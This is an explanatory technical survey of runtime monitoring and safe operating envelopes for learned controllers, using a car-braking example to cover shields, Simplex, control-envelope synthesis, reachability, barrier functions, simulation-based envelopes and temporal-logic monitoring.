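# Runtime monitoring of learned systems against a predicted safe envelope

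## What an operating envelope and a runtime monitor are

An operating envelope is the range of conditions within which engineers expect a machine to stay safe. A runtime monitor is a component that checks whether the machine is still inside that range while it runs. The idea of an envelope comes from aviation, while runtime monitors began in computer science as a lightweight check on ordinary software. Engineers now combine the two because neural networks steer cars and operate software tools, and nobody can fully verify in advance what such a network will do.

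### A car, an obstacle and some vocabulary

In a simple example, a neural network controls the throttle and brakes of a car driving straight toward a stalled truck. The *state* is whatever about the situation affects what happens next. In this example, the distance to the truck and the car's speed are enough to describe it. An *action* is a command the network can give, such as holding speed or braking. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the car observes to an action. The network's policy is learned, and reinforcement learning is a common way to do this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which the learner chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the learner adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time.

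A *trace* is the time-ordered record of one run. Suppose full braking takes 8 metres per second off the car's speed every second. One trace might look like this:

| Time (s) | Distance to truck (m) | Speed (m/s) | Action from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | hold speed |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | brake fully |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | brake fully |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | brake fully |
| 3.5 | 5 | 0 | stay put |

A *specification* states precisely which traces are acceptable. An example is "the car never touches the truck", which this trace satisfies by a margin of five metres.

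A system that has not crashed yet may still be unsafe, though. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has broken no rule yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the rule now from the smaller set of states from which the car can keep satisfying it indefinitely. The largest such set that any controller could achieve is the *true safe set*. Engineers seldom know it exactly, so they work with a *predicted envelope*, which consists of the states, and the actions allowed in each, that they calculate to be safe. They base the calculation on an *environment model*, a description of how the world responds to actions. For the car described earlier, the model includes the braking figure, which implies that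 a stop from 20 metres per second takes 25 metres. At the one-second mark the car has 30 metres, so it is inside the envelope with 5 metres to spare.

"Never touches the truck" is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the car eventually pulls up within ten metres of the truck. Leslie Lamport drew the distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made it precise. If a run violates a safety property, there is a finite opening stretch of the run after which no continuation could satisfy the property. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch.

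A monitor can identify the moment when a car hits a truck. If the car instead sits 50 metres away with its engine running, the monitor can't identify a moment when the car has failed to pull up, because it might still set off. The car is safe even if it never does anything useful. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If the car must pull up within one minute, a monitor can report a violation when the minute runs out. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property, so a designer can always split a mixed requirement and see which part a monitor can check.

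### Once round the loop

Before the car moves, engineers compute the predicted envelope from the specification and the environment model. The policy then drives, and the sensors record the *observed behaviour*, row by row. The monitor compares each new row with the envelope. If a row falls outside, the monitor raises an alarm, and either a simple braking controller or a human takes over, or a computer only logs the alarm. Afterwards, somebody has to work out why the observed behaviour differed from the prediction.

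Suppose the same car is on a wet road, where full braking removes only 5 metres per second each second, but the model is unchanged. At one second the car has 30 metres of room and the model predicts that it needs 25 to stop, so the monitor raises no alarm. The policy brakes. At two seconds the model predicts a speed of 12 metres per second, but the car is doing 15, with 12.5 metres left. Even on a dry road it would need 14 metres to stop from that speed, so the monitor raises its alarm. The alarm comes too late, because the car needed 40 metres to stop from its original speed on the wet road, and it was already 40 metres from the truck half a second into the run, before the policy began braking. It hits the truck at 10 metres per second.

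The policy did nothing in that run that the envelope ruled out, but the environment model had no entry for the road surface. This mismatch is *underspecified* because the description omits something that decides the outcome. A mismatch is *non-optimal* when the model is right but the policy does worse than it could have. An example is a policy that holds its speed for an extra half second on a dry road and starts braking at 20 metres, when braking earlier would have worked. The two mismatches might look much alike on a crash report, but the first calls for a better model and the second for a better policy.

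A *controller monitor* checks that the envelope allows the chosen action, and it would have caught the late braking in the dry-road example. A *model monitor* checks that the world's response fits the environment model. Only a model monitor could detect the problem in the wet-road example, and it would need evidence while the car can still stop in time, such as from an earlier touch of the brakes.

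### Reporting and enforcing

Verification before operation checks every run a system could produce against its specification. In model checking, for example, a program searches all possible runs of a mathematical model for one that breaks the specification. Runtime verification checks only the current run. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace of a run and yields a verdict. The paper limits runtime verification proper to detection, so the monitor reports a violation but does not intervene.

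Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, describes a runtime enforcer as a wrapper around the system that anticipates incorrect behaviour and counters it before it takes effect, by suppressing the system's actions or inserting others. He places runtime adaptation between runtime verification and enforcement, because an adaptation monitor may let a violation occur and then remedy it, for example by changing the system's settings so that the error doesn't recur. In a car, runtime verification would light a warning lamp, adaptation might cap the speed for the rest of the trip after a near miss, and enforcement would cut the throttle command before it reached the engine.

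An enforcer has to meet requirements that a reporting monitor does not, because a faulty enforcer can spoil a run that was going well. Cassar takes two such requirements from earlier work. An enforcer is sound if it always enforces the property, and transparent if it leaves a well-behaved system's behaviour unchanged. An enforcer that kept the car permanently parked would be sound but not transparent.

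Terminology varies between fields. Control engineers speak of "run time assurance", which Hobbs and colleagues use to mean a mechanism that alters unsafe commands. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses "runtime verification" for an arrangement in which a failed check must trigger some remedy.

### Why checking beforehand is not enough

A network that works from a camera cannot be tested on every possible input, which rules out the simpler approach of checking it exhaustively once and then trusting it. Even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, there are more than 10^24000 possible images.

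Testing a sample of situations is impractical for a different reason, because it would take too long to show that failures are rare enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb: if a system has run for *n* hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failure. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Supporting that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies on test. The requirement for cars is less demanding, but testing would still take too long. People in the United States die on the road at a rate of a little over ten per billion miles. A target of one per billion miles, at an average of 25 miles per hour, comes to one death in 40 million hours of driving, or some 4,500 years.

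Airliner certification rests on a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work, with testing as a supplement. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that when engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a design contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Engineers can't start with that confidence in a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and inspecting its weights, often millions of them, doesn't reveal how it works.

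Researchers have mathematically proved some neural controllers safe, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such networks are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. Even a flawless proof is about a model, and it no longer guarantees safety when the real system departs far enough from that model, as the car did on the wet road. Leucker and Schallhart conclude that when a proof depends on assumptions about the environment, a monitor should check those assumptions during operation.

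For AI systems that write text and call software tools, even what is being checked can change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover what these systems can do after training instead of specifying it beforehand. An outside supplier may also update the underlying model without notice, leaving earlier checks that describe a system no longer in use.

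A monitor may itself depend on learned components. Conventional navigation equipment can check whether an unmanned aircraft is inside a fixed block of airspace, and engineers can assure that equipment by established methods. But a monitor for a self-driving car needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from more neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software classified her by turns as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on the same software to locate road users would probably not have raised an alarm.

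### From flight envelopes to shields

The word "envelope" came to this field from aircraft design. *Flight maneuvering envelope* (2002), a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations that dates from 1964, plots airspeed against load factor, roughly the number of g the wings must bear. The structure must be strong enough at every combination on or inside the boundary, and the same diagram helps to set the aircraft's operating limits. This envelope is simpler than the car's because it shows what the airframe can withstand at a given moment, but not whether a pilot close to the edge can still recover.

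In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which focused on keeping a system recoverable. Its Simplex architecture pairs a sophisticated controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, fully verified one. The sophisticated controller stays in charge as long as its commands keep the system in states from which the simple one could still stabilise it. Sha's later paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. The aircraft's normal flight software is complex and highly optimised, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

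Shields, which appeared in the 2010s, correct a controller's individual outputs, whereas Simplex switches to a different controller. An earlier enforcement method, due to Schneider, halts a program when it breaks a rule. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) observed in *Shield Synthesis* that a hardware controller cannot halt, because it must output a signal at every step. In their example, a traffic light controls the crossing of a highway and a farm road. A small circuit placed after the timing software can ensure that the two roads never have green lights at the same time, however complex the software is, and it changes the output only when necessary. The designer writes down a few critical rules, and an algorithm generates the shield from them. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, to protect the system during training as well as afterward.

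*Towards proving runtime properties of data-driven systems using safety envelopes* (Breese, Kopsaftopoulos and Varela, 2019) explicitly returned to the vocabulary of aviation, modelling its "formal safety envelope" on an aircraft's performance envelope. The envelope records which proved properties hold under which assumptions, so that a monitor can show a user which proofs apply to the current state. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats monitoring with a fallback as a common architecture for learned controllers, and examines whether a command that is safe now still leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission. Shield research has also expanded to settings with several learners or incomplete observations, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on that work.

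### False alarms and missed violations

A monitor can make two kinds of error: a *false alarm*, when it signals danger but no violation is coming, and a *missed violation*, when a violation is coming but it gives no signal.

Both errors can occur even when the monitor works correctly. On the wet road, the monitor made the right comparison but missed the collision because the predicted envelope included unsafe states. Such an envelope is *unsound*. If the engineers respond by assuming wet-road braking at all times, the envelope requires 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. On a dry road, the monitor will then sound at 30 metres, where the car could comfortably stop. This envelope is *conservative* because it excludes safe states. With a single fixed braking figure, the engineers can reduce one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, they need a better description, in this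 case one that includes the state of the road.

Whether a false alarm or a missed detection is worse depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with a fighter jet. Lift doors that reopen for nobody are a small nuisance, and people can take the stairs, but doors that fail to detect a person can injure someone. Since 2014 the F-16 has carried a system that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Its designers still ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot had told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

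## How a safe envelope is computed before operation

Where engineers draw the envelope's boundary largely determines how often a monitor raises false alarms or misses violations. A car that has not crashed may already be unable to avoid crashing, so the envelope must contain only *recoverable states*, meaning states from which some sequence of actions prevents a crash indefinitely.

### The car's envelope

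On the wet road, full braking takes *b* = 5 metres per second off the car's speed every second. A car at speed *v* needs *v*/*b* seconds to stop, and its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*b*) metres. At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is 40 metres. The recoverable states are those where the distance *d* to the truck is greater than *v*²/(2*b*).

The car's margin is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). Under full braking the margin stays constant, because both distances shrink by the same amount. A car that starts braking with a margin of three metres stops three metres from the truck. If the margin is already negative, braking can't make it positive.

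The network may choose to do something other than brake, and its computer can change the command only once per control period *T*, here a tenth of a second. Before the envelope allows the car to accelerate at *a* = 2 metres per second squared, it has to allow for a whole period in which the car speeds up and nothing can intervene. In that period the car covers *vT* + *aT*²/2 = 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs another 40.8 metres to stop. Acceleration is therefore safe only if

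*d* > *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*),

which is about 42.8 metres. Between 40 and 42.8 metres the car can still stop, but it must not accelerate. A slower computer makes the limit stricter: with a control period of half a second, the car would need about 54 metres.

These formulas cover a drive of any length because the envelope has two properties. Every state in it satisfies the safety rule, and from every state in it, at least one action keeps the car inside for another period. The car can therefore stay inside indefinitely. A set with both properties is called a *controllable invariant*. The set of all states with *d* > 0 has only the first property.

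### Envelopes with a proof

In *CESAR*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) obtain the same two formulas for a train that must stop before the end of the track it has permission to use. They call the result a *control envelope*, which lists the available actions and the condition under which a controller may take each one. The controller is free to choose among the permitted actions, so the same envelope can be used with a fuel-saving controller, a fast one or a neural network.

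The method uses differential dynamic logic, a language for proving statements about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. An engineer describes the car as a short program. Each cycle of the program sets the car to accelerate or brake, and distance and speed then follow their differential equations for at most *T* seconds. The cycle can repeat any number of times. The formula [program] *P* means that *P* is true after every possible run of the program. To prove the car safe, the engineer proves [program] (*d* > 0) for every starting state in the envelope. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X reduces this formula to arithmetic, one logical rule at a time, and a decision procedure then checks the arithmetic.

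The method's inputs are the equations of motion, the possible actions, the safety rule and assumptions such as "braking is positive". The result is a machine-checked proof that the safety rule holds for unlimited time. Tools can also generate a monitor from this proof. The proof is symbolic, so it covers every positive value of *a*, *b* and *T*. The arithmetic limits how far the method scales, because in the worst case computation grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

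### As much freedom as safety permits

An envelope that contains no states is trivially sound but useless, so engineers want a *permissive* envelope, one that rules out no more than safety requires. Kabra and colleagues rank one envelope above another if it covers more states or, when both cover the same states, if it allows actions under broader conditions. Their tool, CESAR, takes a program with blank conditions and tries to fill in the most permissive ones.

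CESAR treats this as a game between a perfect controller and the environment. At each turn the controller picks an action. The environment then decides how long the control period lasts, up to *T*, and whether there will be another. The states from which the controller can always win form the largest envelope possible with those actions. This definition is exact, but a monitor can't use it directly because it would have to solve the game while the car was moving.

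CESAR therefore simplifies the game by first requiring the controller to choose one action and keep it forever. If the car's controller chooses braking, it wins whenever *d* > *v*²/(2*b*). A controller that can win under this restriction can also win without it, so the answer is sound. CESAR then works out when each action keeps the car within these winning states until the next turn, which gives the 42.8-metre limit for acceleration.

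Limiting the controller to one action can make the envelope too small. In one test problem, a robot in an L-shaped corridor can move only left or down, at a fixed speed. In the vertical arm it can move down forever, but in the horizontal arm it has to go left first and turn down at the corner, so the envelope for a single action excludes that arm. When CESAR allows one switch between actions, the envelope grows to include the horizontal arm, except for a dead end beyond the corner. This works only if the corridor is wider than the distance the robot covers in one control period, since otherwise it might miss the turn. Allowing a second switch doesn't enlarge the envelope further, which is enough to establish that no larger finite number would either.

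To test whether an envelope is optimal, Kabra and colleagues solve the game from the environment's side, computing states from which it can force a violation whatever the controller does. If these states and the envelope together cover every state that the assumptions permit, the envelope cannot be enlarged. For the car, this means proving that no strategy, including accelerating, works once *d* is at or below *v*²/(2*b*). The proof compares two copies of the system, one that always brakes and one that may do anything. It shows that the braking copy is always at least as safe on a chosen measure, so no other strategy can work if braking fails.

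CESAR found envelopes for eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each on a laptop, and KeYmaera X proved all eight safe. Six were optimal, although the team tested for optimality by hand. The other two problems, one of them a parachute jump, have equations of motion without a convenient exact solution, so CESAR had to approximate.

CESAR can handle only problems in which the controller picks from a list of actions and the physics then runs for a limited time. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025; final version 2026) removes that restriction by letting both players, the controller and its environment, make choices anywhere in the program. For example, the truck in front of the car can now be moving and brake without warning, instead of being stationary. The controller can also choose from a continuous range of actions, or decide when to intervene instead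 of waiting for the next period. If it decides when to intervene, the model has to rule out strategies that avoid a crash only by interrupting so often that time never reaches it.

The newer tool works backwards from the goal. For each decision point, it computes a formula describing states from which the controller is known to win the rest of the game, and it permits only choices that lead to such states. It solved five problems that CESAR could not, in 21 to 233 seconds, including one in which a vehicle has to keep switching direction forever. The paper also proves that a most permissive envelope always exists. In general, though, no algorithm can check actions against that envelope, so the tool looks for simpler formulas that a monitor can evaluate quickly, and these may be more restrictive. The tool is also slower than NYCS, an older and more specialised tool. On 25 generated problems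 in which a quadcopter had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, NYCS solved all 25, while the newer tool solved 17 and ran out of time on the rest. However, NYCS needs concrete numbers and can't produce a single envelope that covers every value of a parameter.

### Reachable sets

Systems with many variables are often too complex for symbolic proof. *Reachability analysis* starts with a numerical set of possible states and calculates another that contains every state the system could be in a moment later. Suppose the car is between 60 and 61 metres from the truck, its speed is between 19 and 20 metres per second, and the policy may choose any acceleration from −5 to 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the distance is between 57.99 and 59.125 metres and the speed is between 18.5 and 20.2 metres per second. These ranges include some impossible combinations. For example,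 a car still 59.125 metres away must have been braking, so it can't be moving at 20.2 metres per second. Including impossible states doesn't make the envelope unsafe, but it makes it more conservative.

A computer can follow these sets only for a limited time. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) covers unlimited time with a *robust control invariant set*. If the system starts anywhere in this set and takes any action the envelope allows there, it must be back in the set at the next control moment. It may leave the set in between, as long as it doesn't break the safety rule. Checking one period is then enough, by the same reasoning as for the car. "Robust" means the calculation includes disturbances, such as wind, up to a stated size.

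How well this scales depends on how the computer represents the sets. Hellwig and colleagues note that computation time grows exponentially with the number of state variables for Hamilton–Jacobi methods, but only polynomially for many methods that push whole sets forward in time. They use *zonotopes*, shapes built from a centre point and a list of line segments, which take little computation to move and stretch.

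However, the fast tools round their numbers, and nobody has formally verified their highly optimised code, so an error could put an unsafe state inside the envelope. Hellwig and colleagues therefore compute the set with a fast tool and check the result with KeYmaera X. The hardest part is proving that one zonotope lies inside another. A numerical solver computes a candidate matrix that would prove this, and KeYmaera X only has to check the matrix, with some slack for rounding. The two examples so far, a one-kilogram mass on a line and a simplified jet engine, are small, with two state variables each. For the mass, Hellwig and colleagues confirm the containment by eye on a plot and note that their new rule for proving containment could supply the formal proof.

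### Barrier functions

A *barrier function*, written *h*, reduces the envelope to a single number for each state. The number is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition for a controller that acts in steps:

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(state), where 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Every state in the safe set must have at least one action that satisfies this condition. Distance alone does not meet the requirement, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second, one metre from the truck, will hit it whatever the car does. The car's margin does meet it, because braking leaves the margin unchanged.

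The parameter γ is the share of the margin that the car may use up in one step. At 20 metres per second, with the margin as *h*, it leads to these minimum distances:

| γ | Brake (m) | Hold speed (m) | Accelerate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | 42.8 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 44 | 45.6 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 60 | 68.1 |

With γ = 1, the condition gives the same limits as the control envelope. Smaller values make the car approach the boundary more gently, but they also forbid some safe actions.

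If *h* starts at zero or above, then after *k* steps it is at least (1 − γ)^*k* times its starting value, which is never negative, so the system stays safe. *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this as a lower bound that decreases exponentially. With γ = 0.1, a car that begins with a margin of 20 metres must still have at least about 7 metres after one second.

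*Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) adds that a system which starts outside the safe set will converge back to it if it can keep satisfying the condition there. The car can't satisfy the condition outside the safe set. For example, with 35 metres left at 20 metres per second, its margin is −5 metres, and full braking keeps the margin at −5 metres until the car crashes.

Evaluating *h* while the car drives takes little computation, but finding a suitable *h* can be hard. For systems with polynomial equations, engineers can turn the search into an optimisation problem, but Hellwig and colleagues report that this often scales poorly unless engineers already have a controller that keeps the system inside the set. Engineers also train neural networks to act as barrier functions, but some of these networks fail in use.

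The guarantee also weakens when the model is only approximate. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) calculates by how much, for controllers designed on a compressed description of the real system. For the car, its result means that if the model can misjudge the next margin by up to 10 centimetres and γ is 0.1, the margin may fall as low as −1 metre. The engineers would then have to compute the envelope as if the truck were a metre closer. This allowance is the error divided by γ, so a smaller, more cautious γ lets small errors build up more.

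### Envelopes estimated from simulation

When a system relies on a neural network to interpret camera images, engineers run the whole system many times in a simulator to estimate where it starts to fail. They use simulation because nobody has an equation for how the network will react to something like a shadow on a runway.

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, computed a safe envelope at NASA's Ames Research Center for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, and a simple controller steers using those estimates. Each simulated trip down the runway took about three minutes, so they could not test every starting position. Their tool, SYSAI, fits a statistical model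 to the completed runs and uses it to choose the next one, concentrating on places where safe and unsafe results seem to meet. The resulting map gives the furthest the aircraft will probably stray from the centreline for each starting position and heading. He and Schumann drew the safety boundary where that distance reaches 40 feet. The onboard monitor approximates the safe region with a simple shape, such as an ellipse, and checks that the aircraft starts inside it.

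The simulations also revealed limits unrelated to steering. The network's training images all came from 9 a.m. It did worse on darker images from earlier in the morning, and after 2 p.m. the system practically stopped working because of the aircraft's own shadow on the runway. He and Schumann therefore set a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. They also simulated dirt on the lens. One network performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. A second was worse on average but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor can switch to it when dirt appears on those parts.

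This envelope is specific to two networks, and retraining them could move its boundary. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, MLCSHE, that avoids this problem. The study used Pylot, an open-source self-driving system, in the driving simulator CARLA. MLCSHE generates obstacle-detector outputs instead of testing one detector, and searches for combinations of output and traffic situation that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. The results apply to any detector that could produce those outputs.

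The boundary is probabilistic because CARLA moves pedestrians at random, so two almost identical cases can end differently. For each simulated case, MLCSHE estimates what share of similar cases ended in a violation. A case lies near the boundary if that share is close to a chosen threshold, 10 per cent in the experiment. The search keeps one population of traffic situations and another of detector outputs. It combines members of the two, simulates the pairs, and breeds new members from those closest to the boundary.

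Each case had 29 dimensions, and each search was limited to 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each. MLCSHE found an average of 167 distinct boundary cases over ten searches, compared with 67 for a standard genetic algorithm and fewer than one for random search. A case counted if the whole confidence interval for its violation share lay within nine percentage points of the threshold. When Sharifi and colleagues tightened this to just under three points, only the genetic algorithm found any boundary cases. At about one percentage point, no method did, because 1,300 simulations were too few to estimate the shares that precisely. MLCSHE is therefore better at finding many parts of the boundary than at locating any of them exactly.

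Engineers can use simulation for systems that no proof method can handle, including complete driving software with several neural networks. However, the result is only an estimate based on the cases they ran, and they may miss a failure that occurs under conditions between two of those cases.

### What each envelope takes for granted

Suppose the car accelerates for one period at exactly its 42.8-metre limit and then brakes fully. If one of the assumptions behind that limit is wrong, it comes up short:

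| Assumption | What is actually true | Shortfall (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking removes 5 m/s each second | It removes 4 | 10.2 |
| The control period is at most 0.1 s | It lasts 0.3 s | 5.7 |
| The truck is stationary | It reverses towards the car at 1 m/s | 4.1 |
| The measured distance is correct | It is 2 m too long | 2.0 |

Each method adds assumptions of its own:

- **Proofs in differential dynamic logic** assume that the real system follows the equations of motion, and that the prover's arithmetic procedure is correct.
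- **Reachable sets** assume that disturbances stay within their stated bounds. Without a separate check like the one by Hellwig and colleagues, they also assume that rounding and software errors do no harm.
- **Barrier functions** assume that the controller satisfies the condition at every single step. The version given here checks only the moments between steps, which is enough for a car driving straight at a truck, but a drone could dip below its minimum height and climb back within one period.
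- **Simulated envelopes** assume that the simulator resembles the real world and that the tested conditions include the ones the system will meet. The runway envelope also assumes that the networks stay the same. MLCSHE's boundary survives a new obstacle detector, but it still depends on the rest of Pylot, and Sharifi and colleagues tested it only for driving in towns.

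## Checking observed behaviour against a formal specification

To compare a trace with a safety rule automatically, engineers write the rule in a language where each statement has an exact meaning. One widely used language is *linear temporal logic*, which adds words about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The main time words are *next* (in the following row of the trace), *always*, *eventually* and *until*.

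### From a rule to a verdict

The rule "the car brakes until it has stopped", applied from the one-second mark of the dry-road run, requires the car to stop at some point and to be braking in every row before that. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses *formula progression*, a common way to check such rules. After each row, a program rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. An "until" rule always unfolds in the same way. Here, either the car has stopped in the current row, or it is braking in that row and the same rule applies from the next row on.

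At one, two and three seconds the car is braking but still moving, so the rule stays unchanged. At 3.5 seconds the car has stopped, and the rule becomes "true". If the car had released its brakes at two seconds while still moving, the rule would have become "false".

The monitor gives one of three verdicts on each rule. A rule is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, *violated* if no continuation does, and *not yet known* otherwise. The first two verdicts are final.

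The program also has to simplify the rule as it rewrites it, or the rule can grow exponentially. Poor simplification can also delay a verdict. The rule "in the next row the car is either braking or not braking" is true before any row arrives, but a simplifier that looks at one moment at a time recognises this only a row later. Amjad and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that progression gives exactly the right verdicts if the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes that exact verdicts need a PSPACE-complete computation, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The paper uses a weaker version that runs in polynomial time but cannot recognise all such formulas.

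Engineers can instead do the heavy computation before operation. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a finite-state machine that combines an automaton for the rule with one for its negation. While the car drives, the machine only changes state as each row arrives. It reports a violation once no continuation could satisfy the rule, and satisfaction once no continuation could satisfy the negation. The note extends this design to systems whose parts run concurrently, so that the verdict doesn't depend on the order in which the record lists independent events. But for such systems, the size of the monitor can grow faster than a tower of exponentials of any fixed height.

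### Rules that no finite trace can settle

While a run could still continue, a monitor can reach only one of the two final verdicts on some rules. It can report a violation of a safety property but can't confirm that the property holds. For "the car eventually stops", it can confirm the rule once the car stops but can't report a violation.

Other rules can't receive either verdict. Suppose the car must test its brakes infinitely often. After any finite trace, the car might keep testing them forever or never test them again, so the verdict stays at "not yet known" however long the monitor watches. *Monitorability* refers to whether, and in what sense, finite traces can settle a rule. Adding a deadline, such as "at least once every ten minutes", lets a monitor detect violations, as it does for other liveness properties.

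Amjad and colleagues use rules of this form to show that a monitor can't always derive a rule's verdict from the verdicts on its parts. The rule "the car tests its brakes infinitely often, or from some point on it never tests them" is true of every run. A monitor that handled the two halves separately would never reach that verdict, because neither half ever gets a final verdict.

### Measuring how close the car came

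*Signal temporal logic* applies the same operators to measurements such as distance, over stated windows of time. It also gives each rule a *robustness score*, which measures how comfortably a trace satisfies the rule or how badly it violates it. The score follows from the structure of the rule:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The distance is more than 5 m | Distance minus 5 |
| Not A | A's score with the sign reversed |
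| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| Always A, within a window | A's smallest score in the window |
| Eventually A, within a window | A's largest score in the window |

Suppose the rule is "always at least 5 metres away" and the monitor measures distances of 12, 9 and 6.5 metres. Each reading's score is its distance minus 5, which gives 7, 4 and 1.5 metres, and the score for the whole rule is the lowest of these, 1.5 metres. A further reading of 4.2 metres would lower it to −0.8 metres. The trace satisfies the rule if this score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

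Scores are harder to interpret when a rule combines different units. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a cart that has to balance a pole. The score is the smaller of two numbers: 12 minus the pole's tilt in degrees, and 2.4 minus the cart's distance from the centre. A score of 1 could mean one degree of tilt or one unit of track to spare, and engineers would have to rescale the two before comparing them.

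A good score on the wrong rule can also be misleading. Two seconds into the wet-road run, the car was 12.5 metres from the truck, so it scored 12.5 metres on "never touches the truck", but it needed 22.5 metres to stop. Scoring the stopping margin instead gives −10 metres, which is accurate but too late to prevent the crash.

### Testing an action before it takes effect

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, make the same point with a water tank that must not overflow. A monitor that checks only the water level raises its alarm when the tank is already overflowing, so they check the controller's decision before it reaches the valves. Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 99.8 litres and the controller acts every half second. An inflow of up to 0.4 litres per second is safe until the next decision, so the monitor rejects a request for 0.8.

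An engineer could work out this test for a tank by hand. ModelPlex derives it automatically from a model that a theorem prover has already shown to be safe, like the control envelopes described earlier. It starts with the condition that some run of the model's controller begins with the values measured before the decision and ends with the values after it. An onboard computer can't easily check this condition directly, because the model may contain choices, loops and differential equations. Before operation, the prover therefore rewrites the condition one proof step at a time until only arithmetic on measured values remains. The monitor evaluates this arithmetic while the system runs. If the test passes, a run that meets the original condition must exist.

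For the car, the resulting controller monitor is the earlier acceleration formula with the requested acceleration in place of *a*, provided that the request is within the car's limits and the car won't stop within the period. At 20 metres per second on the wet road, the car needs more than 42.8 metres of room to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the network outputs this command with only 41 metres available, the test fails, and a shield or fallback controller can replace the command.

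*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) applied ModelPlex to a published safety model for self-driving cars, in which the vehicle ahead may be moving. The model reduces the safe distance by the distance that vehicle would travel while braking as hard as it can. If the truck were driving away at 10 metres per second and could brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, it would travel another 6.25 metres before stopping, and the limit for accelerating would fall from 42.8 to about 36.6 metres.

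The test needs only the values before and after a decision, so it doesn't matter how the controller made that decision. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives the formula for a simple car whose controller sets the speed directly. The formula checks that the new speed can't carry the car past the obstacle within one period and that the controller hasn't altered the recorded position. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) derives a similar test for the accelerations a neural network may choose.

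As Strauss and Mitsch explain, the safety proof shows that every state the model can reach is safe, and the test shows that the model allows the step the real system took, so the result of that step is safe too. The monitor's correctness proof covers the link between the test's arithmetic and the model. It rules out errors such as checking a condition only at the end of a period when it has to hold throughout.

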